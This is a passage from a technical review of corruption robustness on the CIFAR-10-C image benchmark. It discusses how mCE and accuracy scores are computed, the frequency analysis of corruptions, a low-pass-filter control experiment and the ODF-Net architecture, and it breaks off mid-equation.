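# Robustness to common image corruptions without corruption-aware training: what structural gains on CIFAR-10-C do and do not establish

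## The CIFAR-10-C benchmark and how its scores are read

Corruption robustness is an image classifier's ability to label pictures correctly even when they are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. Researchers call these degradations common corruptions. They are not designed to fool a particular classifier, as adversarial attacks are, and a person can usually still tell what the picture shows. CIFAR-10-C is a widely used test of corruption robustness on very small photographs. A researcher trains a neural network on one set of images, runs it on degraded copies of another set, and counts the correct answers.

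The two broad ways to improve a CIFAR-10-C score are to alter the training images so that the network learns to cope with degradation, and to change the network itself while leaving the training images alone. Authors who change only the network often conclude that its structure has made it robust. Whether that follows depends partly on how they compute the score and on what they count as leaving the images alone, and both vary from paper to paper.

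### Building the corrupted images

The original CIFAR-10 dataset contains no deliberate corruptions. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is only 32 pixels wide and 32 high. A cat's ear may cover three or four pixels, so damage to fine detail can easily damage the object's outline as well.

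Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They released it alongside their main benchmark, ImageNet-C, which uses full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the test images' labels and ran every image through programs that each imitate one kind of damage. The usual benchmark uses fifteen of these programs, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra for each family of corruptions.

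| Family | The 15 usual corruptions | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Shot noise imitates the graininess that comes from light arriving in discrete units. Impulse noise is a colour version of the black and white specks known as salt-and-pepper noise. Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted pane. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions, and pixelation appears when software enlarges a low-resolution picture. Among the extra corruptions, speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes the colours stronger or weaker.

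Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 test conditions. The released files, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), store each corruption in its own array, which starts with all 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. The 750,000 images of the usual benchmark are therefore the same 10,000 photographs in 75 corrupted versions each.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the four extra corruptions for validation, so that researchers could tune a method without fitting it to the test. On CIFAR-10, many authors add them to the test, which is why some papers report 15 corruptions and others 19. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 for the CIFAR version and 15 for ImageNet-C. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the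 number as 19 but lists the usual 15. Papers that report 15 corruptions may also use a different set. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, test on 15 that include speckle noise and Gaussian blur but leave out Gaussian noise and frost.

Averaging over 19 corruptions instead of the usual 15 matters very little for large gains but can matter a good deal for small ones. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training objective of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to make it rely more on coarse image content. The change raises average accuracy over 19 corruptions from 68.33% to 68.60%. Over the usual 15 in the same table, average accuracy rises from 68.06% to 68.24%, a gain about a third smaller.

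### Accuracy, drop and mean corruption error

The simplest score is corruption accuracy (mCA), the percentage of correct answers averaged over all corruptions and severities. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the undamaged test images (clean accuracy) minus corruption accuracy. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 70% corruption accuracy has a drop of 20 points.

The third score, mean corruption error or mCE, causes most of the confusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for the fact that some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divided a network's error on each corruption by the error of a reference network on the same corruption, and only then took the average:

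$$
\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}(f_0)}
$$

Here $E_{c,s}(f)$ is the error rate of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, $f_0$ is the reference network, and $C$ is the set of corruptions. Authors usually multiply the result by 100, so the reference network scores 100 and lower scores are better.

Three conventions are in use, and they differ in the choice of $f_0$. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, and remarked that any baseline would do. Yin and colleagues divide by the errors of their own baseline, a network of the same design with ordinary training. Other authors do not divide at all. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, use the AlexNet convention on ImageNet-C but report plain average error on CIFAR-10-C. Patel, Kaphle and colleagues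 (2026), in *ODF-Net*, define mCE as 100 minus corruption accuracy, and they warn in a footnote that their values do not compare with normalised ones. (Mathematically, leaving out the division is the same as choosing a reference network that gets every image wrong.)

The conventions give very different numbers for the same predictions. ODF-Net-18, the smaller network of Patel and colleagues, has an mCE of 24.0 when its errors are not divided by a baseline's. Dividing its error on each corruption by that of their ResNet-18 baseline gives an mCE of about 83. A reader who finds an mCE of 24 in one paper and 64 in another therefore cannot tell from those figures which network is better.

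### Why accuracy can rise while mCE hardly moves

Corruption accuracy and normalised mCE can give quite different impressions of the same models. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet once with ordinary training and once with random Gaussian noise on every training image. The noise raised average corruption accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9%, which looks like a solid improvement, but it lowered normalised mCE only from 100 to 98.

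Three of the fifteen corruptions are enough to see why.

| Corruption | Error, ordinary training | Error, with Gaussian noise | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 32.3% | 7.7% | −24.6 | 0.24 |
| Fog | 10.0% | 28.1% | +18.0 | 2.80 |
| Contrast | 17.8% | 43.0% | +25.2 | 2.42 |

On shot noise and fog alone, average error falls from 21.2% to 17.9%, so accuracy improves by about three points. But the average of the two error ratios is 1.52, so mCE rises from 100 to 152. The measures disagree because accuracy weights every image equally, while normalised mCE weights every *proportional* change in error equally. Since the baseline rarely failed on fog, each point lost there counts about three times as much as a point gained on shot noise. The ratio is also asymmetric, since it cannot fall below zero but can reach ten on a corruption with a baseline error of 10%.

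The thirteen ratios other than fog and contrast average about 0.73, which would give an mCE of 73. Including those two raises the mCE to 98, cancelling nearly all of the gain.

Corruption accuracy is the share of these particular images that the network classifies correctly, and normalised mCE is the factor by which its errors have changed on an average corruption. Both scores are valid, but a method that does very well on noise and badly on fog, as is common among the methods discussed here, will look better on corruption accuracy than on normalised mCE. The maintainers of the benchmark's code, in notes reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, advise readers to check all 15 corruptions in every paper, because some methods help on some corruptions and hurt on others, and some excel only on noise.

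The accuracy drop has a different weakness, which is visible in the same experiments by Yin and colleagues. They also tried adversarial training, which adds small worst-case perturbations to the training images, and AutoAugment, a learned policy of varied image transformations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Drop | mCE (own baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 100 |
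| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 82.9 | 10.8 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 81.0 | 6.3 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 86.1 | 10.8 | 64 |

Adversarial training has by far the smallest drop but the worst mCE. Its drop is small largely because it loses nine points on clean images, so the drop is measured from a lower starting score. Gaussian noise and AutoAugment have the same drop to one decimal place, although they are clearly not equally good.

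Conversely, corruption accuracy can rise only because clean accuracy did. To account for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich devised the relative mCE, which divides a network's average increase in error under corruption by AlexNet's. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100, but a relative mCE of 105. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the newer networks were mostly better classifiers. So a claim about structure needs at least clean accuracy and the scores for individual corruptions alongside the average.

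### What counts as training without corruptions

Augmentation is the random alteration of training images. It runs from changes that almost everybody makes to outright rehearsal for the test:

1. No augmentation. The network trains on the images exactly as they are. Patel and colleagues do this, without even flips or crops.
2. Flips and crops. Software mirrors the images at random and cuts them slightly differently each time. This is so routine that Hendrycks and colleagues label it "Standard", and the ordinary training of Yin and colleagues includes it.
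3. General policies such as AutoAugment, whose designers tuned it for accuracy on clean images. The full policy includes changes of brightness and contrast, which are also test corruptions, so Yin and colleagues removed both before using it.
4. Mixtures designed for robustness, such as AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image. Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation they thought might overlap with the benchmark, including changes of colour and sharpness, and used no noise or blur.
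5. Noise or blur, such as the Gaussian noise in the worked example.
6. The test corruptions themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask anyone who does it to state it clearly.

Whether training on Gaussian noise counts as training on the test corruptions depends on which test a paper uses. Gaussian noise is one of the usual 15 corruptions, but it is not on the list used by Yin and colleagues, which does include the similar shot noise. Training on a similar corruption also helps a lot. Yin and colleagues trained networks with one corruption left out, using all the others they could apply to training images, and tested each network on the omitted corruption. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 94.5%, with defocus blur among the training corruptions. Accuracy on fog, which has no similarly close match in the set, rose from 90.0% to 90.6%.

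Researchers set two main limits on the training allowed in tests of corruption robustness. Wang and colleagues define corruption robustness as performance after training on data that contain none of the test corruptions, which permits AugMix and even some kinds of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly allow uniform noise. Researchers who design robust architectures are usually much stricter, and use "without corruption-aware training" to mean training with only flips and crops. This stricter limit is more useful for claims about structure. Under it, corruption-aware training is any training on images altered to make the network robust to corruptions, whether or not the alterations match the test. That includes AugMix but not flips and crops. AutoAugment is an awkward case because it was designed to improve clean accuracy but also raised corruption accuracy by almost nine points.

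The dispute is sharpest over AugMix. Patel and colleagues write that AugMix works by exposing the network to mixtures of corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that the benchmark's corruptions appear only at test time, and they took steps to ensure this. Patel and colleagues' description is correct only if "corrupted" means "visibly altered" rather than altered by the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. However, training images can resemble the benchmark's corruptions even when the two sets of operations don't overlap. Rotating a 32-pixel image by a few degrees requires interpolating between pixels, which usually softens fine detail a little, so a policy with no blur in it may still train the network on slightly blurred images.

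Training can also include corruption that the description of the training data omits. Ranabhat and colleagues report only random crops and flips, but their extra training term compares the first three convolutional layers' responses to each input with their responses to a low-pass-filtered copy, which lacks fine detail. They argue that this differs from adding blurred images to the training set, and technically it does, since the filtered copy affects only those layers. But training still uses blurred input, so it would be odd to describe the result as robustness to blur from clean images alone.

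Finally, a designer can fit the network to the benchmark even when training only on clean images. Someone who tries ten architectures and publishes the one with the best CIFAR-10-C score has used the test corruptions to choose the method. A corruption is held out only if it played no part in training or in choosing the method. An old copy of the benchmark's code repository, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, also includes the maintainers' caution that improvements on the smaller-scale CIFAR-10-C "may be much less indicative of ImageNet-C improvements", though the later notes do not.

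### From clean training to a claim about structure

Patel and colleagues give a recent and unusually clear example of this reasoning. ODF-Net replaces the last stage of a ResNet with a second pathway built around fixed edge filters. Trained without augmentation, the smaller version reaches 75.97% corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 70.16% for an ordinary ResNet-18, with nearly identical clean accuracy. Much of the improvement comes from noise and blur. On glass blur, accuracy rises from 52.3% to 69.7%. They write that "robustness arises from the architecture", although in discussing limitations they claim this only for the configuration as a whole.

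The argument has three steps. The training images contained no corruptions, so the network cannot have learned to handle them from examples. Its gains are largest on noise and blur, which disturb local texture but leave an object's coarse shape recoverable. Therefore the network's structure makes it robust by leading it to rely on shape.

Training only on clean images rules out rehearsal of the corruptions as an explanation for a higher CIFAR-10-C score, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect fine detail, so a network that merely smoothed its input, without representing shape, could also train on clean images and do better on those corruptions.

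## Frequency measurements, and what a smoothing filter gains by itself

Testing whether smoothing explains a robustness gain requires a measure of how much of a corruption is fine detail. It also requires a comparison network that smooths its input but is otherwise ordinary. Yin and colleagues supplied both for CIFAR-10-C.

### Images as sums of waves

The measuring tool is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. For one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image $X$, the coefficient of each wave is

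$$
\hat X[u,v] = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{a=0}^{31}\sum_{b=0}^{31} X[a,b]\; e^{-2\pi i\,(ua+vb)/32}
$$

$X[a,b]$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $a$ and row $b$, and $u$ and $v$ count the wave's light-dark cycles across and down the image. Both $u$ and $v$ run from −16 to 15, which gives 1,024 coefficients, as many as there are pixels, so the transform loses no information. The coefficient at $u=v=0$ gives the average brightness. At $u=5, v=0$ the wave forms five vertical stripes, and at 16 cycles the stripes alternate with every pixel, which is the finest pattern the grid can hold.

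Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle, or phase, gives the position of the crests. The squared magnitudes add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. Engineers call this total the energy, so we can measure how much of an image's energy lies in slow waves (low frequencies) and how much in fast ones (high frequencies).

Low frequencies dominate in photographs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the decline of energy with frequency as close to a power law. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue that this imbalance is why trained convolutional networks are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. A stretch of sky or the body of a horse contributes mostly low frequencies, while fur and grass contribute high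 ones. A sharp outline needs both, so an object's shape isn't purely low-frequency information.

Networks still make heavy use of high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 50% when only high frequencies were left and the images looked almost blank to a person. It exceeded 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the images were little more than blobs of colour. A network that has learned to use nearly invisible patterns will lose accuracy when noise covers them.

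### How much of a corruption is fine detail

To measure a corruption, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean image from the corrupted one. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of $X$, the change is $C(X)-X$, and its share of high-frequency energy is

$$
\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}
$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter, which keeps fast waves and deletes slow ones. They average this share over all the images and all five severities.

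Their $H$ keeps a 27 × 27 block of coefficients around the highest frequency, which covers every wave with at least three cycles in *both* directions, 729 of the 1,024. This is a generous definition of "high", since three cycles across the image means a wavelength of more than ten pixels, about a third of the image's width. Oddly, the definition also counts fine vertical stripes as low-frequency, because they don't vary from top to bottom.

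The ranking of most corruptions follows from what they do to the pixels:

- Noise changes each pixel independently, so its energy spreads evenly over all the coefficients. Its high-frequency share is about 729/1,024, or 71%, far above that of a photograph.
- Blur multiplies each coefficient by a factor that is near 1 for slow waves and near 0 for fast ones. The slow waves barely change and the fast ones vanish, so the change consists mostly of the image's own fine detail with the sign reversed.
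- Lower contrast pulls every pixel towards the average brightness $m$. If $C(X)=m+k(X-m)$ with $k$ below 1, the change is $(k-1)(X-m)$, a faint negative of the picture itself. Its energy is therefore mostly low-frequency, like the picture's.
- Fog adds broad, cloudy patches of brightness, which are slow waves almost by definition.

*Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2020) instead classes Gaussian blur as a low-frequency corruption because it removes high-frequency information, citing Yin and colleagues. Both usages are reasonable, but they describe different things. Blurring leaves an *image* with mostly low frequencies, but the *change* it makes to the image lies mostly in high ones. This can confuse comparisons between papers, because a method that helps against "low-frequency corruptions" may help against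 blur or against fog, and smoothing helps against blur but hurts performance on fog. Here, "high-frequency" always refers to the change.

Blur is also less extreme than noise in its frequency content. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) gives each of the 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions a low-frequency score, which is higher the more low frequencies outweigh high ones. Fog scores highest at 12.9 and Gaussian noise lowest at 3.6. Glass, defocus and Gaussian blur score between 7.0 and 7.8, but zoom blur scores 10.4 and motion blur 10.6, the same as frost.

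### The low-pass control

A low-pass filter deletes fast waves and keeps slow ones, and its effect on noise is easy to calculate. Suppose every pixel receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected noise energy is then $\sigma^2$ in each of the 1,024 coefficients. A filter that keeps only the 15 × 15 block of lowest frequencies, up to seven cycles in each direction, keeps 225 of them:

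$$
\frac{225\,\sigma^2}{1024\,\sigma^2} \approx 0.22
$$

So 78% of the noise energy disappears, and the typical size of the noise falls to $\sqrt{0.22}\approx 0.47$ of what it was.

A photograph loses far less. If its energy falls with the square of the frequency, a common approximation, the filter removes about 23% of the energy in the picture's variation around its average brightness. It removes a much smaller share of the total energy, because the average passes through unchanged. The ratio of the picture's variation to the noise rises by a factor of about 3.5, even though the filter contains no information about cats, ships or any other class.

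Yin and colleagues put this filter in front of a WideResNet-28-10 and trained the network with flips and crops but no noise. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 77.3% to 83.0%. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 73.2% to 91.6% on pixelation, but it fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog, from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, and from 96.3% to 92.4% on clean images.

The table gives the change for each corruption, calculated from their results, next to the changes for Gaussian noise training and adversarial training. The corruptions run from lowest to highest frequency, as scored by Chan and colleagues.

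| Corruption | Low-frequency score | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Low-pass filter | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.9 | 90.0 | −8.1 | −18.0 | −17.3 |
| Contrast | 12.1 | 82.3 | −13.1 | −25.2 | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 12.0 | 94.9 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −7.9 |
| Snow | 11.5 | 85.1 | +1.8 | +3.3 | −2.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.6 | 80.8 | +5.3 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Zoom blur | 10.4 | 80.5 | +9.4 | +1.2 | +2.3 |
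| Elastic | 10.1 | 86.0 | +2.4 | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| Pixelation | 8.2 | 73.2 | +18.4 | +16.7 | +12.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 7.8 | 72.7 | +16.6 | +6.3 | +9.4 |
| Defocus blur | 7.5 | 84.6 | +6.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 56.8 | +30.9 | +23.7 | +23.4 |
| JPEG | 6.5 | 80.1 | +4.0 | +10.7 | +5.3 |
| Speckle noise | 3.8 | 70.4 | +4.6 | +21.3 | +11.4 |
| Shot noise | 3.7 | 67.7 | +6.7 | +24.6 | +15.0 |
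| Impulse noise | 3.6 | 54.3 | +5.7 | +28.8 | +14.5 |
| Average | | 77.3 | +5.7 | +5.6 | +3.7 |
| Clean images | | 96.3 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −9.0 |

This is the control against which to read any claim that a network's structure makes it robust. A fixed filter, with nothing in it that represents shape, gained 5.7 points of corruption accuracy on clean training images. ODF-Net-18 gained 5.8 over its own baseline. The two experiments differ in network, augmentation and list of corruptions, so the near-equality is a coincidence, but it does show that a gain of that size needs no elaborate explanation. (Without Gaussian blur and speckle noise, which aren't among the usual 15, the filter's gain is 5.0 points.)

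The control also shows a problem with the idea of clean training. Putting a smoothing filter at the front of a network is mathematically the same as blurring every training and test image before passing it to an ordinary network. Whether the filter counts as architecture or as image processing depends only on where one draws the network's boundary. So even when a network is trained on "clean images only", the layers that do the classifying may never have received a sharp image.

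That equivalence also helps explain why the filter gains much more on several kinds of blur in the table than on noise, even though the arithmetic about noise suggests it should help most there. It gains five to seven points on each of the three noises. Gaussian blur, pixelation and the four blurs of the usual benchmark together account for all of the average gain, while the three noises add just over a point to the average and the losses on fog, contrast and brightness subtract nearly two.

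This is likely because blur mainly removes frequencies that the filter already keeps from the network, so blurred and sharp pictures give the layers after the filter similar inputs. The filter also removes 78% of the noise's energy, but the remaining 22% lies in the frequencies the network now depends on. Training on Gaussian noise has the opposite pattern, with gains of 21 to 29 points on the noises and small losses on defocus and motion blur. So "more robust to high-frequency corruptions" can describe at least two different results, and doing very well on noise takes something this filter does not provide.

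Yin and colleagues also tried a high-pass filter at the front, which removed only the waves with zero cycles in at least one direction. Average corruption accuracy fell to 67.5%. Accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on clean images and 1.9 on fog, but by 18.1 on impulse noise.

Yin and colleagues report only one filter width for this control on CIFAR-10-C, so a better width might gain more. They also don't report the spread between training runs. The trade-off is much worse on full-sized photographs. On twelve corruptions from ImageNet-C, a low-pass filter that kept a 45 × 45 block of coefficients raised average accuracy only from 50.9% to 52.4%, while accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.8% on clean images and from 57.2% to 40.3% on fog. The high-pass filter, by contrast, raised accuracy on fog to 64.6%.

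### Heat maps and the trade-off between fog and noise

The scores in the table show which corruptions hurt a network, but each corruption mixes many frequencies. A Fourier heat map shows the network's error at each frequency separately. For each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies $(u,v)$, Yin and colleagues scale the corresponding wave to a fixed norm, add it to test images with a random sign, and record the error rate. They plot the errors on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle. On CIFAR-10 they gave each wave a norm of 4 in each colour channel, which over 1,024 pixels is a typical change of 4/32 per pixel, or an eighth of the full brightness range.

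The ordinary network failed on nearly every wave except the slowest. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both made the network far more robust to fast waves, but they shrank the area of low error in the middle of the map, where the waves are slowest. To check this, Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to the lowest 3 × 3 block of frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

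Their explanation is that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, so it copes better with noise and worse with fog. This fits the ends of the table fairly well, but it fits the middle less well, where adversarial training gains 23 points on glass blur and loses one on defocus blur, although the two blurs have almost the same low-frequency score.

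The evidence so far comes from changing the training images or filtering the input. Chan and colleagues altered the network's frequency preference more directly. They took the gradient of the training loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the loss most, and computed its Fourier transform. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded slow waves in this gradient map. By changing the term's sign, they could push a network in either direction.

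They ran the clearest test on top of a simple form of adversarial training. With no push, accuracy was 63.0% on fog and 69.4% on Gaussian noise. A push towards low frequencies changed these to 56.6% and 76.6%, and a push towards high frequencies to 67.2% and 62.9%. The trade-off therefore responds to the preference itself, at least within this kind of training. (Some of these scores varied by several points between runs.)

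Without adversarial training, the push towards low frequencies raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3% and on glass blur from 50.2% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93.1%. Accuracy on fog didn't fall either, though accuracy on contrast fell by 1.7 points. Chan and colleagues report that a stronger push made overall performance worse. So a mild preference for low frequencies can help with noise without the large losses on fog and contrast that the low-pass filter causes.

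Ranabhat and colleagues tried a similar idea with less success. Their extra training term raised accuracy under corruption by 0.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

Adversarial training also makes networks resistant to adversarial attacks, which smoothing does not. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on low-pass-filtered images relied on low frequencies, as adversarially trained networks do, but had no resistance to a standard adversarial attack. Networks with similar frequency preferences can therefore be quite different in other ways.

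### Where frequency stops predicting robustness

If frequency content alone determined robustness, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained on images with added "fog noise", random noise in which each frequency component has the same typical strength as in the fog corruption. They then tested on the actual CIFAR-10-C fog.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
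|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and by 28 points at the worst. This is surprising because the heat map shows that the network trained on fog noise had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves, which are the components of fog.

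Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs hold most of their energy in low frequencies. Another part of the explanation may be that a spectrum of average strengths omits phase, and so doesn't show how the waves are arranged. Fog and fog noise have matching average strengths, but only fog forms a coherent haze and reduces the picture's own contrast.

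Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found that some kinds of low-frequency training can help. They took a network already trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes and trained it further on images with altered contrast. It improved on fog, frost and brightness, and clean error stayed at 11.8%. It also improved on some types of noise and got worse on blur, which a simple trade-off between high and low frequencies wouldn't predict. When they instead smoothed the first layer's output by penalising rapid variation in it during AugMix training, the usual trade-off returned. Average corruption error fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, but clean error rose to 14.8% and the network did worse on fog, contrast and brightness.

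The frequency account also predicts robustness poorly across a wide range of networks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ImageNet models with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. It measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass-filtered images divided by clean accuracy, and robustness as average accuracy on two sets of corrupted images and one of naturally difficult photographs. Across all 48 models, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness. The correlation was moderate and positive among models without adversarial training, and negative among those with it.

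A preference for *high* frequencies correlated with better robustness, up to a point. This counts against the assumption that less use of fine detail is always better. It doesn't justify depending on fine detail, because even the model with the strongest such preference recognised only 9% of images from high frequencies alone. A measured low-frequency preference is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a network will be robust. This doesn't contradict the filter experiment, which changed one thing in one network.

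In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) keep the basic classification, treating fog as a low-frequency corruption, Gaussian blur as a high-frequency one and elastic transformation as mixed. They add that the effect depends on the images. They compared CIFAR-10 with tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. To see which frequencies a network used, they deleted one narrow band at a time from the test images and recorded the loss of accuracy.

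On the texture tasks, the networks depended on a few of the lowest spatial frequencies, which Şirin and colleagues attribute to background features such as shading. Even the mildest fog cut accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy under fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, the networks used a wider range of frequencies, still mostly in the lower half of the spectrum, and mild fog barely affected accuracy. A low-pass filter would therefore protect poorly on the texture tasks, where the networks already rely too heavily on low frequencies. Its success on CIFAR-10-C depends on the images being small photographs of objects, as well as on the properties of blur and noise.

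*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) also uses heat maps, applying them to ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after the removal of 90% of their weights. It counts a wave as low-frequency if $|u|+|v|\le 8$, a diamond-shaped region quite unlike the one Yin and colleagues use. With one established pruning method, the degradation was 10.5 in the low band and 3.5 in the high band. With the new method, networks degraded less in the low band than other pruned networks, and they also did better on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The paper does not establish whether the frequency result explains the improvement. Because two papers' "low-frequency" scores may cover different waves, comparing them requires the exact definitions.

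### How many separate tests the benchmark holds

Nine of the usual 15 corruptions are noises, blurs, pixelation or JPEG compression, all of which mainly disturb fine detail. The low-pass filter improves results on 12 of the 15 corruptions used by Yin and colleagues and worsens them on the other three. Because an average weights every corruption equally, smoothing can score well even if it helps with only one or two kinds of problem.

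Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to measure this duplication. For a pair of corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of the same network: $m_1$ on images half of which have corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ likewise with $c_2$, and a standard network on clean images. They define a network's robustness to a corruption, $R$, as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is then

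$$
O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}
$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. If training on defocus blur gave 60% of the benefit against motion blur that training on motion blur gives, and the reverse figure were 40%, the overlap would be 0.5. Identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one gives no benefit against the other.

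Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap score for every pair of the usual 15 corruptions on 100 ImageNet classes. The noises overlapped strongly with each other, and there was significant overlap among noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG. Two architectures gave very similar results. They then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and looked at networks that other researchers had already trained for robustness. With AugMix, error relative to AlexNet's fell by 15 points on the overlapping eight and 8 points on the other seven. With a method that trains on adversarially chosen noise, it fell by 21 and 5 points, respectively.

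These scores come from larger photographs, but leave-one-out training by Yin and colleagues suggests the same for CIFAR-10-C. Training on the other available corruptions raised accuracy on unseen shot noise from 67.7% to 93.4% and on unseen pixelation from 73.2% to 93.7%. Accuracy on brightness changes, which was already high, fell from 94.9% to 94.1%.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses overlap scores to build new benchmarks so that no corruption overlaps with the rest much more than another does. For an existing benchmark, the simplest remedy is to regroup the results. Under Laugros and colleagues' split, the low-pass filter gains 11.5 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation in Yin and colleagues' list, and loses 3.0 points on the other corruptions.

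A stricter regrouping counts all the noises as one test, all the blurs and pixelation as another, and each of the remaining six corruptions separately. That makes eight tests instead of fifteen. The exact number is a matter of judgement, since JPEG could reasonably join one of the groups and zoom blur could leave, but the effect on the average is large:

| Change | Average gain over 15 corruptions | Average gain over 8 groups |
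|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | +5.7 | +0.3 |
| Gaussian noise training | +5.6 | −0.2 |
| Adversarial training | +3.7 | −1.3 |

Almost all of the filter's advantage comes from the benchmark counting the same skill several times. AutoAugment, by contrast, keeps 6.6 of its 8.9 points after regrouping. A new architecture that kept its gain after regrouping, without losing accuracy on fog and contrast, would have done something this filter cannot do.

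## One architecture against its baseline: ODF-Net

An architecture that does more than smooth its input should keep most of its gain when similar corruptions count as one test, and it shouldn't lose accuracy on fog or contrast. ODF-Net partly meets this standard. It keeps 3.9 of its 5.8 points when the usual 15 corruptions are combined into nine groups (instead of eight, because frost adds one). It also gains on contrast, where the low-pass filter lost 13 points, but it loses accuracy on fog. Patel and colleagues credit the gain to the network's structure, and they describe the design in enough detail to work out what each part can do.

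### From photograph to edge maps

ODF-Net processes each image in two separate streams. The first is an ordinary ResNet that takes the colour image. The second, the structural stream, averages the three colour channels into a grey image $x_g$ and runs edge filters over it.

An edge filter is a small grid of weights that software slides across the image, multiplying and adding at each position. ODF-Net builds all of its filters from two standard ones, the Sobel filters:

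$$
G_x=s\,d^{\mathsf T},\qquad
G_y=d\,s^{\mathsf T},\qquad
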